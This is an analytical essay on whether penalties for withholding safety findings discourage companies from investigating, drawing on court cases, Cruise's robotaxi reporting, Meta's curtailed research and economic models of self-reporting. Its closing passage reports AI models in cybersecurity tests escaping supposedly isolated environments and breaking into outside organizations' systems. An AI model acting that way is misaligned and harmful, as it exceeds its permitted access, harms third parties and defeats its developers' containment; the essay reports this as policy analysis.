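### How judges have treated predictions of chill

Companies have often told judges that they will stop examining themselves candidly if their opponents can use the results, and judges have often been unconvinced. The leading example in California's federal courts is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, injured his back in a fall that he blamed on oil from leaking mooring equipment. He asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company handed over heavily redacted excerpts and withheld the rest under a "privilege of self-critical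 analysis", which some courts had recognized in order to protect frank internal reviews. The trial judge accepted this, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent.

The appeals court reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial with the minutes available. It held that routine safety reviews "will rarely, if ever, be curtailed" just because plaintiffs might obtain them. It reasoned that companies conduct such reviews to avoid lawsuits and to keep a reputation that attracts employees and customers. Carmakers had kept testing their cars even after an internal memo weighing the cost of a safety improvement exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages.

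Two years earlier, in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, the Supreme Court had refused to shield a university's confidential tenure reviews from an agency investigating discrimination. The university predicted that reviewers would become less frank. The Court accepted that some might, but thought others would respond by supporting their opinions with specific examples.

Defenders of candor penalties can draw an inference from these rulings, though neither directly concerns such penalties. If companies keep reviewing their own safety when the results may be used to sue them, a penalty they can avoid by telling the truth should deter them even less. The inference is plausible, but the judges relied on general knowledge of how organizations behave. The *Dowling* opinion cites no study of whether companies review less after losing a privilege, and the carmakers' example shows only that companies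 continue the tests they need to sell cars.

The Ninth Circuit also said that disclosure is more likely to stifle candid analysis of an accident that has already happened than the safety committee's routine work, and it did not disagree with a trial court that had protected parts of a railroad's accident report. Red-teaming a model before release resembles the committee's work, while reading old logs to find out whether an agent broke into someone's server resembles an accident investigation. The court's concern about chilling candor was therefore strongest for the kind of work that a developer with an archive of unread logs would have to do.

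Some trial courts have acted on that fear. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes rulings that protected an Amtrak committee's accident analysis and another company's investigative files, although the basic facts of the accident in the second case remained open to discovery. The privilege is less likely to protect a company against a regulator. The *Dowling* opinion notes that another appeals court had refused to apply it when a government agency sought the documents. In a later case before the Fifth Circuit, Kaiser had claimed a similar privilege against subpoenas from the federal mine-safety agency. Two lower-court judges privately reviewed some pre-accident documents and ruled that they were not privileged.

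### Cruise: a company that looked and did not tell

The clearest recent case of a technology company withholding safety information from regulators involves Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

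The best account of what followed is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). A contractor photographed a trail of blood at the scene that night. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted that the car had driven on after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian under it. Managers discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. By the time Cruise briefed its regulators later that morning, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, and notes from a preparatory meeting called it "the biggest issue".

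Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging in those briefings. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". But the engineer who played it had a poor internet connection, and the picture froze or went blank during the meetings with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The officials at those meetings didn't ask about the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transportation officials, who noticed the dragging at once and asked about it.

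The CPUC learned even less. A Cruise employee called one of its analysts with approved talking points that left out the dragging. He said he offered to show her the video, but she said he didn't.

It is harder to blame a bad connection for the omissions in Cruise's written reports. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., and less than an hour later it filed a required written report that didn't mention the dragging. The ten-day report omitted it too. Cruise had left that filing to a paralegal, and nobody had told the paralegal to add it. Of the three reports, only the 30-day report described the dragging. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, after it had heard about the dragging from another agency, and the CPUC received it on 19 October.

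Quinn Emanuel attributed this to poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Executives had become fixated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the original collision. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, pointing out that a company trying to hide a video from one agency would be unlikely to send it to another the same day. But the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

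The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, writing that the omission made it harder to judge whether the vehicles were safe. The financial penalties came in 2024.

| Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|
| DMV | Immediate suspension of the driverless permit |
| CPUC | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, a corrective plan and at least two years of additional reporting |
| Justice Department | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

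The CPUC's penalty could have reached $1.5 million, and Cruise had offered $75,000 (Fortune, 2024). Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the final amount. NHTSA's *Consent Order* penalized Cruise for omissions from the two written reports. The criminal case also concerned what Cruise had told NHTSA. Cruise accepted responsibility in a settlement for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more generous view of its motives.

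The three payments add up to about $2.1 million, which is very little for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit hurt Cruise much more. The company stopped driverless operations in every market, recalled 950 systems, cut 24% of its workforce and lost much of its senior leadership. The suspension was only partly a candor penalty, since the DMV also had grounds to doubt that the cars were safe. But the threat of losing a license is stronger than any fine of this size, and the AI laws described earlier don't require a license to develop a model.

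Cruise's main failure was that it didn't pass on what it knew, but it was also slow to investigate. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff didn't know until 6:28, and nobody interviewed the remote operators, one of whom reportedly heard bumps, for more than a week. The company still knew about the dragging before it met its regulators. However, its chief legal officer went into briefings without knowing about it, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that some employees who knew had not told the colleagues explaining the accident to regulators.

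Defenders of harsh penalties can reasonably cite the Cruise case. Federal rules already required prompt and complete crash reports, with penalties that could grow daily, and Cruise's engineers still worked through the night to find out what had happened. Their findings did not reach the people who needed them, and a larger penalty might have persuaded executives to put someone in charge of passing them on. Luu thinks conduct the law firm treats as unconscionable is normal in the technology industry, and most major companies would probably have been less open than Cruise. If so, AI developers may start with similar habits.

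But the case is weak evidence about whether penalties discourage searching, because Cruise could not have avoided investigating after firefighters lifted its car off an injured woman in the middle of San Francisco. An AI developer with ten million pages of unread logs can choose not to read them.

The settlements are a slightly better test because they led Cruise to look at things it might have ignored. It reviewed all its past crash reports to NHTSA and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The review carried little risk for Cruise, since the same order released it from civil penalties over every crash report it had filed up to then. Prosecutors likewise gave the company credit for investigating itself thoroughly and publishing the results. The government got Cruise to do this by punishing the original omission and being lenient about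 whatever turned up afterward.

### What Meta and TikTok measured

Cruise's omission concerned one accident. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University, looked for a more persistent gap in disclosure at Meta and TikTok. It compared the risk assessments that the companies publish under the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess the dangers of their own services, with internal material that emerged from lawsuits in the United States. As summarized in the institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*, the comparison found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data.

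Meta's internal numbers were often precise. Fewer than 2% of minors used many of the safety tools, such as screen-time limits, and Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on optional reminders to take a break. In 2023 Meta found that an Instagram feature that suggests accounts to follow had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request.

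These companies clearly kept investigating their products' risks, even though the Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. That supports the defenders' view that businesses will study their products under a severe regime. It gives less support to their other claim, that severe penalties produce candor. However, leaving an internal figure out of a published assessment is not always a violation, and companies may doubt that the maximum fine will ever be imposed.

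The comparison also leaves out what a company would have learned from studies it decided against, because lawsuits can reveal the results only of studies it conducted. Meta also collected the 2023 figures before any US jury had found a social media company liable for harm to minors from the design of its platform. Now that juries have done so, Meta's lawyers have a much stronger reason to question the need to collect such figures again.

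## The argument for punishing ignorance and crediting disclosure

A mild candor penalty may let a developer hide the risks it finds, while a harsh one may discourage it from looking. Supporters of a third approach would keep a serious penalty for concealment, but treat companies more leniently if they disclose what they find and more harshly if they don't investigate. The idea of leniency for disclosure comes from economists who study why offenders confess. Wagner's proposal would address the failure to investigate by holding companies liable for what they deliberately leave unknown.

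### Why a discount for confessing need not encourage violations

If companies face a smaller penalty when they confess, they might break the law more often. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a regulator can avoid this by setting the reduced penalty equal to the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 factories dump waste illegally. An inspector visits one factory in ten at random and fines each offender $10 million, so a factory that dumps expects to pay $1 million. Now the regulator lets any factory confess, pay just under $1 million and skip the inspection. Dumping costs almost the same as before, so almost the same factories dump. But all 200 now confess, so the inspector visits only a tenth of the other 800, which takes 80 visits instead of 100.

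The discount in this example is 90%, because the inspector catches only one offender in ten. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small. Arlen and Kraakman make the same complaint about the US sentencing guidelines of the time. Under those guidelines, a large company that reported an offense, cooperated and accepted responsibility might get only half off its fine, so it would gain by reporting only if the government had at least an even chance of finding the offense anyway.

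Kaplow and Shavell also mention that an early report can limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic spill. For AI, this benefit may matter more than the saving on inspections, because a regulator that hears about a flaw can warn other developers.

Their model assumes that the factories know whether they dumped. They acknowledge that some offenders don't, such as a firm unaware that the law regulates a chemical it uses. If such a firm has broken the law, it expects to pay about $1 million whether it stays ignorant or investigates and confesses. A discount of this size therefore gives it almost no reason to investigate, even for free, unless it can also stop the violation. The discount has to be larger to get a company to investigate than to get it to report what it already knows.

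### Separate penalties for the offense, the failure to look and the failure to report

Arlen and Kraakman address this by holding a company liable both for the offense and for failing to police itself. In the version they prefer for most cases, the penalty depends on two things the company controls.

| | Reports what it finds | Conceals what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors adequately | Lowest penalty | Intermediate penalty |
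| Does not monitor adequately | Intermediate penalty | Highest penalty |

A company that monitors well and finds nothing also pays the lowest penalty if the government later discovers an offense. Arlen and Kraakman consider giving full credit only to companies that report an offense before the government finds it. They warn that this could make companies monitor too much, because some would spend money just to report first.

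A simpler scheme with two penalties shows why this works when a single fine does not. In the earlier example, monitoring reduces offenders from five to three but raises the chance of detection from a fifth to a half, so no single fine makes the company monitor.

Suppose each offense does $10 million of harm, monitoring costs $5 million, and a company that monitors and reports pays $20 million per detected offense. With an average of 1.5 detected offenses, it expects to pay $30 million in penalties, or $35 million including monitoring. A company that doesn't monitor expects the government to detect one offense, but pays a higher penalty for it. Monitoring is therefore cheaper if that penalty exceeds $35 million.

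The higher penalty also has to make reporting worthwhile once the company has found an offense. Arlen and Kraakman assume the government has an 80% chance of discovering what the company has found, so a $25 million penalty would be enough. If that chance were 25%, the penalty would have to be $80 million. As defenders of harsh penalties argue, concealment that outsiders rarely detect still calls for a severe penalty.

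Arlen and Kraakman would reduce the penalty for a company that monitors and reports, but not to zero, because a company that escapes all liability has too little reason to prevent offenses or to do less of a dangerous activity. Under this approach, an AI developer would still pay something for a break-in that it found in its logs and promptly reported.

Arlen and Kraakman are also skeptical of laws that only keep a company's findings out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had created some form of privilege for environmental audits. They argue that such a privilege removes a deterrent to investigating but gives companies no incentive to investigate, and that it protects guilty employees by denying prosecutors the evidence.

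### The developer's choice with credit and a duty to investigate

A candor penalty of $400 million is already enough to make the AI developer in the earlier example disclose any hazard it finds, which is what a discount for confessing is supposed to do. But the developer doesn't look for hazards, because looking costs it more than staying ignorant.

The table adds three changes to that case, one at a time. The penalty for concealment stays at $400 million throughout.

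| $ millions | Disclosure after a finding | Expected cost of looking | Expected cost of not looking | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh penalty alone | 60 | 7 | 4 | Does not look |
| With credit for disclosure | 25 | 3.5 | 4 | Looks and discloses |
| With credit, and a 2% chance of punishment for an honest omission | 33 | 4.3 | 4 | Does not look |
| With credit, the 2% chance and a duty to investigate | 33 | 4.3 | 5 | Looks and discloses |

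Credit for self-disclosure cuts the cost of disclosure from $60 million to $25 million, which makes investigating slightly cheaper than remaining ignorant. A 2% chance of a $400 million penalty for an honest omission is enough to reverse this, because it adds $8 million to the cost of disclosure. A duty to investigate makes investigating cheaper again by adding an expected penalty of $1 million for not doing so, for example a $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance that the regulator notices.

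Without a duty to investigate, the developer investigates only if disclosure costs it less than 30, so the credit has to be large. Reducing the cost from 60 to 35 would not change its decision. The regulator may not be able to offer enough, because it can waive only its own penalties. If 40 of the original 60 came from private lawsuits and 5 from the repair, waiving every government penalty would leave the cost at 45. The developer would then investigate only if the expected penalty for ignorance were above 1.5, compared with 3 if there were no credit.

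The result is even more sensitive to honest omissions. With the credit but no duty, a developer won't search if it thinks its risk of one exceeds 1.25%, and a developer summarizing ten million pages of logs could easily think so. In this example, every developer that finds a hazard discloses it, so only honest developers that left something out ever pay the $400 million penalty. Kaplow and Shavell find the same pattern when inspectors make mistakes, because the guilty have already confessed and only the innocent pay the full penalty.

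A legislature could solve this without a duty to investigate by exempting honest omissions or choosing a smaller penalty. With the credit and the 2% risk, the developer investigates and discloses if the penalty is between about $87 million and $250 million. Below that range it investigates but hides what it finds, and above that range it doesn't investigate. These limits depend entirely on the invented numbers, and a regulator would have trouble estimating the real ones.

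### Medicare and the "ostrich defense"

US health care law has had to address organizations that avoid discovering their own errors. Hospitals and doctors must return any overpayment from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, usually within 60 days of when they "identified" it. Those that keep the money longer risk liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The Affordable Care Act created this deadline in 2010 but didn't define "identified". AI laws that start a deadline when a developer "discovers" an incident raise the same question of what counts as knowing about a problem.

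In 2012, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed treating a Medicare provider as having identified an overpayment if it knew of one, or if it acted with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Some commenters objected that this would discourage audits, because an audit could create liability. In the final rule, *Medicare Program; Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* (2016), CMS was more concerned about what it called the "ostrich defense". If only actual knowledge counted, a provider could keep the money indefinitely by never checking.

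CMS therefore decided that a provider had identified an overpayment once it had found and quantified the overpayment, or should have done so through "reasonable diligence". Diligence included routine checks as well as following up credible tips. A provider that did little or no checking could be liable if it had received an overpayment.

This was weaker than a full duty to investigate, because a provider that never checked broke no rule if there was nothing to find. Such a rule needs a larger penalty to deter ignorance equally well. In the developer's case, only one search in ten finds a hazard, so the expected penalty when a hazard exists would have to be $10 million to match a duty that costs every developer that doesn't search $1 million.

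CMS estimated that complying with the rule would cost providers between $121 million and $201 million a year. The agency said it lacked the data to estimate how much money the rule would recover, so the rule's adoption is not evidence that it made providers look harder.

The diligence standard didn't last. In 2018, a federal judge held that a similar standard for private Medicare plans unlawfully imposed False Claims Act liability for mere negligence, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *New Year Brings Material Changes to Medicare Overpayment Rule*. The National Law Review identifies the case as *UnitedHealthcare v. Azar*. CMS then changed its rules, and a provider now identifies an overpayment when it "knowingly" receives or keeps one, according to eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Final Rules for Medicare Parts A and B Overpayments*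 (2024) explains that this matches the False Claims Act, whose definition includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The rule probably no longer covers a provider that is only careless about checking, but it does cover one that recklessly ignores warning signs. It is still broader than the willful blindness doctrine, which requires active steps to avoid the truth.

The revised rule also pauses the deadline for up to 180 days while a provider that has found one overpayment conducts a timely, good-faith search for others with the same cause and calculates the total. CMS had discussed such a pause in 2016 but never put it in the regulations, according to Morgan Lewis' *Tick Tock CMS Overpayment Refund Final Rule and Practical Implications* (2024). A provider that doesn't investigate, or does so late or in bad faith, must repay by day 60, as the National Law Review explained when CMS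 proposed the change.

The pause gives a company a reason to keep investigating when it might prefer to stop. An AI developer that finds one break-in should check whether the same agent broke in elsewhere. Without a pause, the developer has to either report before it understands the problem or miss the deadline.

A case against the health care provider Continuum shows why such a pause needs a limit. The National Law Review describes a federal complaint over payments from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. After a tip from New York's comptroller, Continuum allegedly found more than 900 suspect claims worth about $1 million, then repaid them in small batches over two years, including 300 only after the government demanded information. The government relied on the findings of Continuum's own investigation, which is what critics of harsh penalties fear. But the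 alleged violation was the delay, and Continuum could have avoided it by repaying on time.

### Correcting a false report about a dangerous car

While the Medicare rule mostly affects what a company does before it reports, the TREAD Act, a US vehicle-safety law from 2000, affects what people do after filing a false report. The act made it a crime to intentionally mislead the Secretary of Transportation about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, according to the statute's text in govinfo's *Criminal Penalties*.

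The Act includes a safe harbor "to encourage the correction of incorrect or incomplete information", according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Under the regulations reproduced by FindLaw, a person escapes the Act's criminal penalties if they meet two conditions. They must not have known, when they broke the reporting rules, that doing so would result in an accident causing death or serious injury, and they must correct the false or missing report within a reasonable time.

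The safe harbor gives someone who has already deceived the regulator a reason to stop. It isn't needed for honest mistakes, which were never crimes under this provision because it requires a specific intention to mislead. The safe harbor is narrow, covering only the Act's criminal penalties and leaving civil ones in place. Its condition about knowledge also slightly favors people who never asked how dangerous the defect was.

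A similar protection could matter more to honest AI developers under rules that punish negligent or innocent errors. A developer that reports a break-in after three days and keeps reading its logs may discover that its first report left out the worst part. If correcting the report could lead to a penalty, the developer has a reason to stop reading the logs once it has filed. Protecting prompt corrections would remove that reason without requiring the regulator to forgive the break-in.

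### Searches that are meant to find nothing

Companies can respond to a duty to investigate with searches that satisfy the regulator and find very little. Suppose the developer in the example can run a token search that costs $100,000 instead of $1 million and finds a tenth of the hazards that a full search would find. With the credit, the 2% risk and the duty in place, the token search costs about $4.03 million on average, counting the hazards it misses. A full search costs $4.3 million, and not searching costs $5 million. If the regulator accepts the token search, the developer will choose it and miss nine tenths of the hazards that a full search would have found.

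The regulator can deter token searches without catching every one. An expected penalty of $270,000 for a token search, about a quarter of the penalty for not searching, would make it cost as much as a full search. Removing the penalty for honest omissions would also work, because each hazard the developer found would then save it more money. The full search would cost $3.5 million and the token search $3.95 million. Companies are more likely to search superficially when the law requires them to search but leaves them worse off, or hardly better off, for finding something.

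Somebody still has to judge whether a search was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will sometimes get this wrong, and that companies will monitor too little if the standard is too low and too much if it is too high. But they argue that even a badly defined duty produces some monitoring, whereas a single fixed fine may produce none. They add that a court only has to decide whether one more step would have been worth its cost, which doesn't require working out the ideal amount of monitoring.

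That question will sometimes be easy for AI developers. If a model could have scanned the whole archive for a few thousand dollars, a developer that didn't run it will struggle to defend the omission. Red-teaming is harder to judge because it depends heavily on the skill and persistence of the people doing it. Arlen and Kraakman similarly distinguish equipment such as tape recorders, which a court can easily verify, from human effort, which it often can't.

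They also point out that the government can inspect a company's monitoring before anything goes wrong. They suggest this when the harm would bankrupt the company, since an additional penalty would then add nothing. An AI catastrophe could be such a case.

A weak search may be worse than none if it lets a developer truthfully tell the regulator that it looked and found nothing. The Medicare rule partly addresses this problem. Providers may estimate an overpayment from a sample of claims, but they must describe a statistically valid method in their report. Under a similar rule, a developer that read a hundred pages out of ten million would have to disclose that. Sampling works better for billing errors, which tend to repeat, than for rare events. A developer that reads a random tenth of its archive has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing a break-in recorded on a single page.

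## Whether companies stop investigating when their findings are used against them

Meta is the best-documented case of a technology company having its own research used against it. For years it paid social scientists to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people. A whistleblower exposed some of their findings in 2021, and lawsuits later revealed that executives had privately discussed whether to continue the research.

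### Meta after the 2021 leaks

On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, had leaked. Almost a third of teenage girls had told the company's researchers that Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed senior colleagues to ask whether Meta should change how it researches social issues. New Mexico obtained the email in a lawsuit, and Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a Verge article, quotes much of it.

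Zuckerberg thought Meta's competitors avoided criticism by studying less. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and its approach had "worked surprisingly well". YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand". Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies did, and he thought this made people think its platforms contained more of it.

Zuckerberg's email plainly describes the incentive to stay ignorant that critics of harsh penalties warn about, but the punishment that worried him was bad publicity. In the published parts of the email, he complains about journalists and leaks, not fines, and US law didn't require Meta to report such findings to a regulator.

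At least two of the executives who replied wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan, a vice president, called trying to understand these problems "the responsible thing to do", and his colleague David Ginsberg thought the work helped Meta make a good product. Defenders of harsh penalties similarly argue that companies have their own reasons to investigate. But Olivan also suggested limiting the research to areas that already showed a clear correlation between a problem and the use of Meta's products, which would exclude any harm nobody had measured yet.

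Another executive, Guy Rosen, then set out a range of options. The executives chose the mildest, which was to centralize sensitive research so that Meta could better control who saw it. The most extreme option was to disband the teams and hire outsiders when necessary. Meta says it still studies subjects such as teenagers' well-being.

Former employees describe tighter limits on research at Meta. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, said that research teams once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that the company's lawyers had stopped her from doing original research on harm to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. She read public reviews of the apps instead (Savage, 2025).

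At the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Meta had classed suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking as "sensitive" research topics, and that monitors from its legal department then altered, blocked or shut down work on teenagers' safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn added that Meta told researchers not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to describe harm. If that is right, Meta was deliberately ignorant in the strict sense, because it would have learned the answers by asking.

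Meta disputes this account. Its spokesperson said the whistleblowers' disclosure was stitched together to fit a false narrative. Sattizahn (2025), another former researcher, responded that six past and current employees had given sworn declarations and supplied thousands of pages of documents. The senators were campaigning for a bill to regulate Meta, so their summaries warrant some caution. The agreement among researchers from different parts of the company is harder to dismiss.

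Meta had also cut short at least one study that it began before the leaks. In 2020, it worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people gave up Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off further work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative", according to a court filing by school districts suing the company, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect, and another compared keeping quiet about it to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

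Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That objection has some basis, since people know whether they have quit Facebook and some may feel better because they expect to. But a flawed study is usually a reason to run a better one. The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That would have been harder to say if Meta had followed up the Nielsen study. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta stopped investigating because it disliked the result and expected a hostile public to believe it. Nothing in the published account suggests that a candor penalty played any part.

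### Lawyers' advice to limit research

Publicity seems to have been the main worry in 2021, but lawsuits became more important soon afterward. The clearest evidence is a ruling by Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court on 23 October 2025 (Field, 2025, *DC Judge Won't Let Meta Claw Back Discovery Docs*). The District had sued Meta over harm to teenagers and wanted to use four internal documents written between November 2022 and July 2023. Meta said they were confidential communications with its lawyers.

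Courts normally protect such communications, but they make an exception when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Williams applied the exception, writing that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research, and had done so "to specifically limit Meta's potential liability", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She needed to find only probable cause, which is a much lower standard than proof that Meta committed fraud.

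In Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, a Meta spokesperson calls these routine discussions and says that nobody deleted or destroyed any findings. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California declined in January 2026 to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users. The District's appeals court left Williams's ruling in place that July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's challenge.

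Whether the advice was fraudulent matters a great deal to Meta, but it matters less to whether companies are deterred from investigating, because lawful advice to narrow a study also reduces what a company learns. According to Williams, fear of liability for the harm itself led lawyers to give the advice. Her ruling might discourage such advice, because a company that limits its research on a lawyer's instructions can no longer be sure of keeping those instructions secret. It might also lead lawyers to give the same advice by telephone to avoid leaving a written record.

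### The words GM told engineers to avoid

Corporate lawyers worried about internal documents long before Meta's trials. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* in the District of Columbia case cites a 2023 guide for company lawyers titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. General Motors gave its engineers similar advice in 2008, and the public learned of it in 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch.

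The switch could slip out of position while a car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM employees had known of problems with it for about a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. In May of that year GM agreed to pay NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, $35 million for failing to report the defect on time. The settlement papers included slides from the 2008 training that listed 69 words and phrases for employees to avoid in writing.

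GM's list of words to avoid included "safety", "problem" and "defect", along with almost comic terms such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". GM suggested that employees write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

This advice was about recording findings, so an engineer could follow it and still test every switch in the factory. But it could still weaken an investigation. A colleague who searched the files for a safety defect would miss a report that called it a condition, and a manager who read that a part did not perform to design might not realize that people could die.

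GM probably had several audiences in mind. "Corvair-like", another phrase on the list, refers to a 1960s GM car that became notorious through lawsuits and Ralph Nader's book about unsafe cars, so litigation and publicity are both plausible reasons for the list. A candor rule may have contributed too. Carmakers must tell NHTSA promptly once they determine that a safety defect exists, and a memo that called a problem a safety defect would help to show when the deadline began. The $35 million penalty came too long after the slides to explain them. If the reporting duty did influence GM's vocabulary, it did so by making the word "defect" risky to write, and the word "discovers" in an AI law might have a similar effect.

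### What the Meta verdicts mean for AI research

In March 2026 two juries found against Meta in the same week. One was in New Mexico, where the state had accused the company of exposing children to sexual exploitation. The other was in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had made her a compulsive user of Instagram and YouTube from the age of six. Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, said they would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?*

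Much larger sums followed. The table draws on Gil (2026), *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, for the New Mexico child-safety case, and on Olson (2026), *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, for the two largest sums.

| Date | Decision or settlement | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | New Mexico jury | $375 million | Child exploitation |
| March 2026 | Los Angeles jury, against Meta and YouTube | $6 million | Negligent design |
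| August 2026 | New Mexico judge, same case as in March | $567 million | Public nuisance |
| August 2026 | Settlement with states | $17 billion | Teenagers' mental health |
| October 2026 | New Mexico privacy case | $25 billion | Misleading users about privacy |

The last of these is the closest to a candor penalty, although it punished false statements to the public rather than to a regulator. It grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users* (Compton, 2026) reports that jurors counted more than 43 million violations of New Mexico's consumer-protection laws, so the $25 billion total comes to less than $600 per violation. Legal experts expect an appeals court to reduce the total, but the case shows that small penalties per violation can add up to a very large sum. California's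 AI law also sets its maximum penalty per violation, at $1 million, so a developer could owe far more than that if a court counted every misleading statement or unreported incident separately.

In both March trials, the plaintiffs relied on Meta's own records. K.G.M. presented internal documents to show that executives at Meta and YouTube knew about and discussed addictive effects on children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. Boland, who testified in both trials, said the damning findings appeared to contradict how Meta portrayed itself in public. A company can remove such a contradiction by publishing the research, making more modest claims or not doing the research, but only the last option also leaves a plaintiff who alleges negligence without findings to use.

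But YouTube, which Zuckerberg believed had avoided investigating, also lost in Los Angeles. K.G.M. had documents from both YouTube and Meta, so YouTube had evidently discussed the problem more than he thought. Zuckerberg's email also became public, so even a private debate about whether to stop investigating can end up in court.

OpenAI and Anthropic have paid researchers to study how their products affect people and to publish the results. Vanian (2026) wrote in CNBC's report on the verdicts, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, that these companies must now ask whether to keep funding such work or suppress it. Researchers worried mainly about people who use chatbots. Kate Blocker, who works on children and digital media, said AI companies studied how their models behave but left "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect child development.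 The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, which summarizes CNBC's report, says much less public information exists about effects on users than about the models themselves.

The theory of chill predicts that pattern, because research on harm to children is less commercially useful than research on model behavior and more useful to plaintiffs. But the gap existed before the juries reached their verdicts, so the verdicts cannot have caused it. Another possible explanation is that chatbots are new and studies of child development take years. Meta's lesson may still matter more for AI companies than it did for Meta. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but Olson reports that legal experts say it does not protect AI companies, whose models create their own content.

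### AI developers in the summer and autumn of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, researchers had hardly any evidence of how AI developers would behave when their findings could be used against them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, in response, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests.

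Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. Three organizations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the tests were supposed to be sealed off, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the environments, had left them connected. Anthropic found all three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

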